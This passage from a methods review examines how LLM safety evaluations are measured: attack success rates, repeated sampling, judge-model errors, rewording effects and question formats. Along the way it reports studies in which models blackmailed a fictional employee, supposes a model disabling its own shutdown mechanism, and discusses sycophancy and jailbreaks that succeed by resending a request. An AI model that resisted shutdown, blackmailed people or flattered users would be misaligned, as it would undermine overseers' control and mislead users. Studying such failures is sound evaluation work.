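Model B is safer against someone who keeps repeating the first phrasing that comes to mind, but far more dangerous once somebody publishes the wording it fails on. The exposure argument therefore requires a model of who the users are and how they search, which researchers rarely have. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble the ones they tested, and warn that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Angell and colleagues leave modeling ordinary users' prompts to future work. Kaur found that two standard sets of harmful prompts bear little resemblance to 9,089 real user queries. But ordinary queries are weak evidence of how attackers behave, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

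*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that an attack success rate has no clear meaning without a stated threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals and resources and what counts as success. It describes a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The study counted the new attack as successful on a request if at least one of 392 replies succeeded, but gave the older attack only one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

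The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts, as Beyer and colleagues warned. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 unchanged requests 100 times each. Three automatic scoring methods found at least one harmful answer to 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests, while manual inspection found one for about 42%. Even that share is high for requests that nobody had reworded, and the study suggests that conventional safety training may make unsafe behavior less likely without ruling it out.

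### One counterexample and three kinds of claim

Finally, a single violation refutes the claim that a model always follows its specification (its developer's written rules for how it should behave), even if the model follows it under 99 other wordings of the same prompt. Averaging the violation into a 1% failure rate would obscure that the claim is false.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had worked on some of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticized, used this point in a 2025 reply to them. Hubinger agreed with much of the critique, including the need for control conditions, but argued that how much controls matter depends on what a study is for:

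- Controls are critical in research on propensity, because researchers can easily get a model to show almost any propensity by instructing it to.
- The need for controls is mixed in research on the capability for sophisticated misbehavior. One demonstration can be enough if the behavior is too complex to be an accident, but researchers can fool themselves about how complex it is.
- Red-teaming looks for failures in a particular safety process, such as the training that is meant to make a model helpful and harmless. Controls are less relevant because the aim is to falsify a universal claim. Perfect behavior, which Summerfield and colleagues reject as a null hypothesis, is then a reasonable one.

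Whether wording sensitivity is noise or a finding depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a model disables its own shutdown mechanism under one of 100 wordings of a scenario. A claim that the model tends to do this needs the results from the other 99 wordings, because the one failure may reflect an oddity in its prompt. Those results hardly matter to a claim that the model can do it, if disabling the mechanism took a long series of correct steps. A red-teamer can report the one failure as it stands.

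The same experiment can also bear on more than one claim. Summerfield and colleagues criticized an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, arguing that its contrived scenario showed little about how often models would do so in real use. Hubinger replied that the study had always been presented as a stress test. Both can be right, because the result disproves the claim that models never blackmail anyone but is weak evidence that they do so often.

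A single counterexample doesn't show how often a model fails, and Kaur calculates that it can even favor the lower of two candidate failure rates. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 520 prompts to test whether it fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. If the model never fails, the odds in favor of the lower rate increase by a factor of about 14. If it fails once, they still increase by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, however, one failure favors the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5, and no failures favors the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur adds that a reproduced failure shows that a model can produce the harmful output, whereas clean results are little evidence about whether it can when failures are rare.

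Developers also seldom make the universal claim. A published harmless response rate of 99.53% already implies some failures, so another example would not contradict it. Hubinger acknowledges that models don't always follow their specifications, and describes a more modest aim, that the documentation released with a model should discuss all known violations users might have to deal with. For that purpose, a failure that appears under only one wording is worth reporting if users are likely to run into it, so it still matters how often they would.

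## Is the swing larger than the model's own randomness?

If a model refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another, the difference may be random. The model might also have refused once and answered once if it had received the first wording twice. A claim of wording sensitivity therefore requires that results differ more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording.

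### How different equal wordings can look

Model A refuses 95% of the time on every wording, so its wording sensitivity is zero. Suppose an evaluator runs ten wordings 20 times each. On average, the best wording will get 20 refusals and the worst will get about 17.3, a gap of about 13 points. With 100 wordings, the expected gap grows to about 20 points. The gap between the best and worst wording is therefore a poor measure of sensitivity unless the evaluator also works out how large it would be by chance.

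Model B would refuse about ten times out of 20 on its weak wording. The chance that Model A would refuse that rarely on any of ten wordings is less than one in a million, so randomness alone is very unlikely to explain Model B's swing.

An evaluator can also rearrange the variance formula from the case for averaging, where K is the number of runs per wording:

wording variance ≈ variance of the observed rates − (average sampling variance ÷ K)

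A result near zero, or below it, means that the data show no sign of wording sensitivity.

Flip rates need the same care because they rise with the number of runs. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, it has a 1% chance of complying in one run and an 18% chance of complying at least once in 20 runs. To find out whether five wordings produce more flips than chance would, an evaluator should compare one run of each wording with five runs of the original. Zhou and colleagues ran this control on two of their five models.

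Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, use a permutation test, which doesn't assume any particular shape for the noise. They edited descriptions of 100 medical cases, for example by swapping the patient's gender or making the tone more uncertain, and asked two Llama models yes-or-no questions about treatment. The test has four steps:

1. Collect ten answers to the original description and ten to the edited one.
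2. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ, and average this over all the cases.
3. Pool the 20 answers for each case, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and measure the average difference again. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. If this is rare, the edit probably changed the answers.

There were 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and 14 of them passed.

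A failed test doesn't prove that the wording had no effect. On one question, the gender swap shifted the two models' answers by almost the same amount, but only the larger model's shift passed the test, because its answers to an unchanged description varied much less. Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. If a rewording lowers the refusal rate on one request from 95% to 90%, an evaluator needs more than 400 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Pooling many requests makes an average effect easier to detect, but it doesn't help identify the requests responsible.

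### Identical prompts, different verdicts

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures this randomness in refusals most directly. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model received every prompt 20 times with no rewording, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. A seed determines the sequence of random choices. A judge model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

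Larsen scores each prompt with a Safety Stability Index:

stability index = number of replies with the most common label ÷ 20

If all 20 replies get the same label, the index is 1. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its index was 0.50. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. Most of these were nearly stable, and only 7% to 12% of all prompts had a stability score below 0.8. The least stable prompts were mainly requests for song lyrics or passages from books. Prompts containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be more stable, though the correlation was weak.

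A single reply matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.4% of the time. Three replies raised the figure to 95.0%, and ten raised it to 97.8%. Larsen concludes that evaluators should collect at least three replies per prompt. This is good advice for judging individual prompts, but it matters less for estimating the average refusal rate. One reply per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of that average, because unusually cautious replies to some prompts tend to offset unusually compliant replies to others.

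The 18% to 28% range also overstates the randomness a typical evaluator would face, because it combines four temperatures and most tests use one. With five replies at a single temperature, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 9.5% at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1. A change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip, and some flips may come from the judge's inconsistency rather than the model's.

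There were flips even at temperature 0, where the model is supposed to make no random choices. Larsen suggests that these flips come from rounding in the arithmetic of the chips that run the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token.

Commercial models can also vary at temperature 0. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. At this setting, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs on one occasion and 3 of 20 on another. A researcher who had reworded the prompt in between might have reported that the new wording halved refusals. Randomness can't explain another difference in the study. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times through its website but never through the API. The user's prompt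 was the same, so the cause was presumably something in the setup around it.

Averages over a whole test vary less between runs than individual verdicts, but they still vary. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Rerunning the same test changed the gap between the refusal rates for the two kinds of request by 1 to 6 percentage points.

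### What 100 runs per prompt can show

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes running each prompt many more times. Its method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), borrows from reliability engineering, in which manufacturers stress components to expose weaknesses sooner. APST treats each run as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure, estimates that probability from the repeated runs, and multiplies it by the expected number of queries to predict how many failures users will see.

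Broadwater first ran a calibration test on Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model. Its failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater takes the 5.5% as evidence that random failures persist even at temperature 0. But the average can't show this by itself, because a model that always failed on the same 5.5% of prompts and never on the rest would have the same failure rate. To show randomness, a test has to find prompts on which the model fails only some of the time.

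The main experiment provides some evidence of this kind. Four models answered 90 prompts from 18 risk categories three times each, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then up to 100 times each. In every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test. Some of this decline is expected, because a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three runs but only a 37% chance in 100 runs.

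The study's most striking comparison is harder to accept. Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the short test, but failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time in the long one. Broadwater says shallow testing had hidden this difference. However, extra runs make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under the short test's scoring rules, which give half credit to replies that neither refuse clearly nor cause harm, Gemma's replies in the long test would average about 0.88. Three random runs per prompt would almost never produce 0.978 from a model with that average, so something besides the number of runs probably differed between the two tests.

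The result also depends on how failure is defined. Only 5.4% of Gemma's replies and 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's were harmful. Most of Gemma's other failures avoided the request without explicitly refusing it, while most of GPT-OSS-20B's were incoherent.

Repeated runs are also useless as a control if the answers aren't generated separately. A service that stored its first answer and sent it again would make any model look perfectly stable. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a companion paper by Broadwater, reports checking the calibration data for duplicated runs and finding none.

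### Rewording without a control

In Heverin's study of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the failures, meaning variants that got partial or full compliance, were concentrated in a minority of requests. Each request had 25 variants, and GPT-4o refused 1,554 of its 1,625. If every variant had carried the same risk of failure, about 44 of GPT-4o's 65 requests would have had at least one failure (65 × (1 − (1,554 ÷ 1,625)²⁵)), but only 18 did. Heverin doesn't make this calculation, which uses the study's published counts. For GPT-4.1, it predicts about 49 of 66 requests, and only 21 had a failure. For both models, the requests with any failures had about four each, or about 16% of their variants.

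This clustering shows that some requests were much less secure than others, but it doesn't show that rewording caused the escapes. If a model refuses a request 84% of the time in its original wording, 25 identical reruns would also produce about four escapes. Heverin ran each variant only once and didn't rerun the originals, so the study can't fully separate the effect of wording from random variation.

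Heverin adds to the problem by choosing only requests that the model had already refused. A request that the model refuses 84% of the time has an 84% chance of passing a single check. If the model then answers a reworded version, the rewording seems to have undermined a firm refusal, even though the model would have answered the original wording some of the time anyway (regression to the mean).

One of Heverin's results does suggest that the wording itself has an effect. The variants came from five broad styles of rephrasing, and the models' responses differed between styles by more than chance would explain. Sampling variation alone should affect all five equally. But the association between style and response was weak, at 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-4.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some styles also produced requests for less than the original, which may have made the models more likely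 to comply.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran the kind of control that Heverin's study lacks, though on different requests. Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, received several thousand harmless or merely controversial prompts. Whenever a model refused a prompt, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the refused prompts got both refusals and answers across the four repeats. These figures exclude prompts that the model answered all four times, so the share of refused prompts that it answered at least once was higher.

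| Source | Prompts | Replies per prompt | Reworded? | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, four open models | Harmful | 20, across four temperatures | No | 18–28% |
| Larsen, Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 | Harmful | 5 | No | 9.5% |
| Jordan, six commercial models | Harmless or controversial, refused once | 4 | No | 1.9–15.0% |
| Heverin, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Harmful, refused once | 25 | Yes | 27.7% and 31.8% |

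Heverin's figures are the highest, but they come from the largest number of replies. A request with a constant 1.5% chance of an escape on each run would have about a 31% chance of at least one escape in 25 runs. So escapes on around 30% of requests are not enough to show that rewording matters. They don't show that it has no effect either, since the studies used different models and requests.

Jordan's percentages are also rough because they depend on how one counts replies that the two judge models classified differently. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentage ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% across reasonable counting rules. Jordan advises against using the figures to rank models.

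*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) includes this kind of control in its score. The study examines how further training changes small models' answers to questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. When a question gives too little information to answer, the right response is to decline. Rath ran each model twice before the extra training and measured the share of its refusals that became stereotyped answers on the second run. This "churn floor" ranged from under 1% to 27% across models. Rath then reports the effect of training as the excess over the floor. A study of rewording could likewise rerun the original prompts and subtract the flips that occur without rewording.

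### Rewording with repeated runs

Among the rewording studies that included repeated runs, the clearest evidence of a swing larger than the model's own randomness comes from outside safety testing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that use images of a robot at work to score its progress on a written instruction. Researchers scored 300 pairs of robot recordings and instructions ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09 when the instruction stayed the same and 0.52 across paraphrases, so sampling variation can account for only about 3% of the variance between paraphrases.

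The results for misbehavior are less clear. In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training course spent five days testing how rewording affects honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy in 14 models. They used a language model to write 26 kinds of variation, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, then compared the changes caused by rewording with the differences between repeated runs of the original.

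For sycophancy, rewording changed almost every model's scores more than repeating the same wording did. Most models showed the same pattern on honesty and persuasion, but less clearly. The scoring may partly explain this. The judge rated sycophancy on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, which can make small shifts easier to detect than the yes-or-no verdicts it gave on the other two. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction.

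The participants found no consistent pattern across models and tests. More capable models were not reliably steadier, and deeper changes to the prompt did not reliably have larger effects than typos. The main exception was that presenting the prompt as a hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models. A few Llama models accounted for much of that trend, however.

The experiment was very small, with only seven original prompts (two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy) and four runs per variation. If a model misbehaves half the time, chance alone will make the rate in four runs differ from the rate in 20 runs by about 20 percentage points on average. The results are reasonable evidence that wording can affect sycophancy by more than chance, but they provide little evidence of how large or common such effects are.

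Passing the test shows that the change in the text mattered, but not which part of it mattered. Yang and colleagues also compared their edits with ordinary paraphrases that, where possible, changed a similar share of the text. Of the 14 effects that exceeded sampling variation, 12 were not clearly larger than the effect of paraphrasing. This comparison used a stricter statistical test, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a researcher who controlled only for randomness could have mistaken a general sensitivity to wording for a specific response to gender or tone.

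### Why the two kinds of variation overlap

Sampling variation and wording sensitivity are different, but they tend to affect the same requests. Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.5. If the model refused the original half the time, its refusal rate falls from 50% to 38%. If it refused the original 99% of the time, its refusal rate falls only to 98.4%. Requests with a refusal rate near 50% are also the ones where the model's response most often switches between refusal and compliance when the same wording is run again. An evaluator who discards unstable prompts to reduce noise will therefore tend to discard the prompts on which wording matters most.

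Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but it makes the size of a wording effect harder to judge. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses, and the probability of refusal is 51% on one wording and 49% on another. At temperature 0, the model will nearly always refuse the first and comply with the second. This difference will appear on nearly every rerun and easily pass the test, but at ordinary settings the refusal rate would change by only two percentage points.

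A swing that fails the test can still matter for safety. Angell and colleagues found that someone who repeats a request often enough can get a harmful answer without changing a word. Such failures count in the exposure argument because a user can resend a request as easily as rephrase it, but they don't support the invariance argument, which requires evidence that the probability of refusal differs between wordings.

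## Does the swing come from the judge or the question format?

A swing that is too large to be random can still come from the scoring. If a model refuses two wordings of a request equally often, but the judge wrongly marks more replies to the second wording as harmful, the results will show wording sensitivity that the model doesn't have. The format of the question can have a similar effect, because evaluators score multiple-choice answers and free text differently.

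### Twelve versions of the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* isolated the judge's effect by scoring the same replies repeatedly. Six models each replied once to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified every reply under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific and usable information that would enable the harmful act.

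The versions differed in two planned ways. Half told the judge to check each claim in a reply separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half gave the judge an expert persona, and half described the task neutrally. Each of the four combinations had three wordings meant to be equivalent.

Across 12 versions of the judge's prompt, the share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The share varied by more than 13 points for three other models, but by only about 2 for GPT-4.1. Most of this variation came from the wording. The average swing was 13.4 points across all 12 versions and 10.8 points across three wordings of the same combination of planned differences, using the combination with the largest swing for each model. The planned differences themselves changed the average rate by only 1.5 to 3 points. One of the stricter versions addressed the judge as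 a "seasoned content safety specialist" and a more lenient one as a "senior AI safety evaluator", and there is no obvious reason to expect the first to be stricter.

The swing was also concentrated in copyright requests, whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't move at all. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so their swing alone moves the overall rate by about 10 points. Replies to these requests are hard to classify because people disagree about whether, for example, a paraphrase of protected text is harmful. An inconsistent judge may also help explain why copyright requests were among the least stable in Larsen's repeated runs. The judge's instructions moved the rate by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological weapons, where a wrong verdict matters more.

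In the study, 13% of the replies were judged harmful under one version of the instructions, and 37% of the same replies were judged harmful under another. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which version was most accurate.

### What the AILuminate figures measure

Messing varied the judge model as well as its instructions. The data came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the non-profit MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three judge models scored 141 replies under five versions of the instructions, several times each. Messing then estimated how much each source of variation contributed to the uncertainty in the average safety score:

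| Source of variation | What it means | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Item | Some replies are less safe than others in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item and judge together | Judges disagree about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Instructions and judge together | A rewording makes one judge stricter but not another | 12.4% |
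| Instructions | A rewording makes all the judges stricter or more lenient | Under 0.5% |
| Everything else | Includes repeated runs and temperature | About 6% |

Messing calls the judges' instructions "prompts", so the last named source is easy to misread. Each item in this analysis is a fixed pair of a user's request and a model's reply, and Messing never reworded the requests. The figure of under 0.5% is therefore about how judges respond to their instructions, and is not evidence that the tested models would refuse consistently if users phrased their requests differently.

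The shares also depend on the number of items and judges. With 141 items but only three judges, averaging reduces the effect of differences between items far more than the effect of differences between judges, so the judges' share is much larger for the average score than it would be for a single verdict. Because the judges rated 94% of the replies safe, most of the disagreement was about a few borderline cases.

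Rewording the judge's instructions moved results by up to 20 points in the HarmBench study but hardly mattered in Messing's. Both findings can hold because the HarmBench study used a single judge, so its swing combines a rewording's effect on judges in general with its effect on that judge in particular. Messing separated the two and found that nearly all of the effect was particular to each judge. Averaging over several judges should therefore remove much of it. Messing projected that three judges with three sets of instructions would roughly halve the standard error of a test that used one of each.

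### When a judge's mistakes look like wording sensitivity

Neither study shows that judges create swings between different wordings of a request. Evaluators usually score all the wordings with the same judge and the same instructions, so a strict judge raises the harmful rate on every one of them. What matters is how the judge's mistakes are distributed:

measured harmful rate = (true rate × share of harmful replies caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless replies flagged)

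If the judge is equally accurate on every wording, subtracting the rate for one wording from the rate for another gives:

measured swing = true swing × (share of harmful replies caught − share of harmless replies flagged)

The term in brackets can't be greater than 1, so such a judge makes the average swing look smaller than it is. Suppose Model B never gives harmful replies on its strong wordings and gives them half the time on its weak wording. A judge that catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones will report rates of 10% and 45%, a swing of 35 points instead of the true 50.

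Flip rates are different, because even evenly spread mistakes add up across wordings, just as they do across repeated attempts at an attack.

A judge can create a swing in the average only if it is more accurate on some wordings than on others. This could easily happen, because a reworded request may get a reply in a different style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as lists, news reports and stories. Human labels confirmed that the rewriting had almost never changed whether a reply was harmful. The judge released with HarmBench missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form but 36% when they were rewritten as stories. It also wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless replies when they were rewritten as stories. In total, it would have flagged 55 of the 100 original replies and 39 of the stories,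 a swing of 16 points. Another judge, Llama Guard 3, would have flagged slightly more of the stories than of the originals, 58 compared with 54.

Changing the request can have a similar effect. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automatic judges with reference labels on a Chinese safety benchmark, before and after transforming the benchmark's questions. Disagreement rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and harm category. The reference labels are imperfect because a model helped produce them and experts checked only samples.

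How often automatic judges make mistakes depends on what they have to decide. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labeled 185 replies to harmful requests. Two automatic judges matched the final human labels on refusal for 182 and 183 replies. They did somewhat worse at identifying unsafe help, with 178 and 177 matches, mostly because they flagged harmless replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence than at assessing advice in regulated fields such as finance.

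These error rates limit how much of a swing can come from the judge. If a judge misclassifies no more than 2% of the replies to each of two wordings, it can't distort the difference in refusal rates by more than 4 points. A 20-point swing must then come mostly from the model.

Judges can be far less accurate on replies to deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges performed only slightly better than chance. This result applies to hard cases, because the researchers labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

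### Scoring rules that misread the reply

Some evaluators score replies with simple rules instead of a judge model, and these rules can be much more sensitive to the form of a reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rules account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in capability tests. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the wording of the instructions, the answer labels and how the prompt asked for a reply.

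They first scored the results with standard rules. For multiple-choice questions, the rule picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model writes. For most of the open questions, a program extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one. They then rescored the replies with a judge model, which compared the meaning of each reply with the correct answer.

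On one set of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the standard rule ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. Using the judge instead cut the standard deviation from 28 points to 0.5. It also made the rankings of four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. A carefully written rule could do just as well. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

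Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, which they present as evidence that templates hardly matter. But the other 27% got at least one right answer and one wrong one, and on the benchmark with the least agreement, the figure was 48%. An average can stay nearly constant while individual answers change, as Zhou and colleagues found for unsafe replies.

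It is unclear how far these results apply to safety. The study included no refusals, and its judge had an answer key. A safety judge has to decide what counts as harm, so replacing a crude rule with a judge will not always reduce the variation as much.

For refusals, the best evidence comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* by David Gringras of Harvard University. Gringras scored 11,622 replies with both a judge model and a rule that looked for common refusal phrases. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, it turned a 3.6-point rise for a DeepSeek model into a 14.2-point drop. These errors arose partly because the rule tended to misclassify long explanations as partial compliance.

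Anonto and colleagues used a similar rule for ParaGuard, so some of the inconsistency they found may come from how politely a model phrased its answers.

Gringras found an even simpler error while comparing several software packages for building agents. A program meant to extract the letter of the model's chosen answer read the pronoun "I" as the answer when a reply began with words like "I can determine that". Because one package produced wordy replies and another produced single letters, the error widened the gap between their scores to 48 points. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. A rewording that only made a model's replies wordier could have caused the same error.

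### Multiple-choice and open questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* mainly reports a pre-registered study, meaning that Gringras published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The study covers 60,112 scored responses from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four safety benchmarks. The comparison of question formats is a smaller follow-up. Gringras fixed its design in advance but describes the results as exploratory. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open versions, under two setups, giving 4,400 responses.

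The October 2026 revision reports these shares of safe or correct answers:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

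The question format also changed which model appeared least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 did best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42.1%. On open questions, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

Gringras attributes these gaps to measurement rather than to differences in "latent safety", meaning the models' underlying safety. The same models answered the same questions, but a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open ones. Each gap therefore reflects the whole procedure, including what the model was shown and how its answer was scored.

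This is a good reason not to compare one model's multiple-choice score with another's open-question score, but it doesn't show that the models behaved the same way in both formats. A multiple-choice question about the user's opinion lists the flattering answer as an option, while an open question leaves the model to come up with an answer. Gringras suggests that this might explain some of the sycophancy gap. If so, the models did agree with users more often when they saw the options, which would be a finding under the invariance argument. The idea of latent safety assumes that a model has a level of safety independent of the format, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

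The judge may also have scored the open answers too leniently. Gringras argued against this in an earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. A lenient judge should have raised the open-question scores on the two control tests as well, but one score barely changed and the other fell. The revised paper is more cautious, because the judge had separate grading instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient about sycophancy but strict about facts. A model that checked 30 of the open answers about social bias found no overly lenient verdicts, but Gringras acknowledges that having people rescore the answers would be a stronger test.

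The revision is evidence that such gaps can be fragile. The gap on the social bias benchmark fell from 16.2 points in the forum post to 4.8 points in the October revision, because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-question score stayed at 99.2%. It would therefore have been a mistake to cite the earlier figure as a property of the models.

Gringras also tested whether an average over several benchmarks and scaffolds could reliably tell models apart. The reliability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variance in the models' average scores comes from stable differences between the models. It ranges from 0, where the average gives no information about those differences, to 1, where the differences should hold up on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Leaving out the sycophancy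 benchmark raised it to 0.58.

The calculation uses only five models and four benchmarks, so the interval includes almost everything from useless to very good. Gringras concludes that a single composite score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. The data don't show that composite scores are worthless, although the forum post came close to that claim, based on an estimate of 0.000.

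### Swings that better scoring doesn't remove

Scoring errors can't easily explain flips that remain when people read the replies. Human graders in Hua and colleagues' study still found that the template changed the verdict on 27% of questions, and Heverin's flips also came from replies coded by hand. Agreement among several judge models is weaker evidence against scoring error because the models can make the same mistakes, but it does make one judge's unusual reading of its instructions a less likely cause of the swing.

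Changes in format can also happen outside a test. One of the scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding* splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and combines the results. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options before making those calls. The share of safe answers across the four benchmarks was 68.6% with this scaffold and 75.9% without it. In a smaller test on two of the benchmarks, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth.

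If an evaluator wants to know how biased or truthful a model is in general, much of this loss looks like an artifact of a test that depends on its answer options. But Gringras calls the loss "operationally real", because a company that used the same scaffold for the same task would get the worse answers. That company needs to measure the safety of the whole system, including the effect of the change in format.

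Missing options also can't explain every effect of the scaffold. The refusal benchmark uses open-ended requests, which have no answer options, and the same judge scored the replies in both conditions. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the unsafe requests without the scaffold and 83.2% with it.

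## Did the rewording leave the request unchanged?

Even if a change in behavior after rewording exceeds the model's own randomness and comes from the model rather than the judge, it can be a reasonable response to two different requests. Researchers who treat wording sensitivity as a defect usually call their edits superficial or meaning-preserving. But "superficial" can mean that an edit changes few characters or that it gives the model no reason to respond differently. For example, adding "not" to an instruction changes very little text but reverses the meaning, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing anything that matters.

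*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is an IBM catalog of 68 automatic text edits. Tran compared how much text the edits changed with a judge model's verdicts on whether the meaning stayed the same. The correlation was only −0.37, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on meaning.

### From typos to added roles

The table shows six kinds of edit to an invented request, "How do I get into a locked car?", starting with the kind least likely to change what is being asked.

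| Kind of edit | Edited request | Is it the same request? |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and layout | The same words with an extra line break | Yes |
| Typos | "How do I get into a lokced car?" | Yes, if the text is still easy to read |
| Synonyms | "How do I break into a locked car?" | Often, but this one suggests that the car isn't the user's |
| Tone | "Tell me how to get into a locked car right now!" | The task is the same, but there may be an emergency |
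| Hypothetical framing | "In a novel, how might a thief get into a locked car?" | Doubtful, because the user may want a scene and not a method |
| Added roles or limits | "I'm a locksmith. In general terms, how do I get into a locked car?" | No, because the role is new information and the limit asks for less |

Making a shutdown instruction clearer, in a test of whether models resist being turned off, also belongs in the last row.

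Tran's judge accepted every formatting edit and 74% of word-level edits, such as typos and synonyms. It accepted far fewer of the edits that put a persona or an emotional appeal before the prompt, and Tran thinks these can reasonably be read as changing the message. But Romanou and colleagues class personas and emotional phrases as meaning-preserving, along with typos. Their test is whether an edit keeps the expected answer and the information needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the cases they checked passed. That test suits a mathematics problem, which has the same answer whoever asks, but not a borderline safety request, where the right response can depend on who is asking and why.

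Many paraphrasing studies mix changes from several rows of the table. Heverin's variants included roles, limits and hypotheticals. ParaGuard, the collection by Anonto and colleagues, included softened and hardened keywords.

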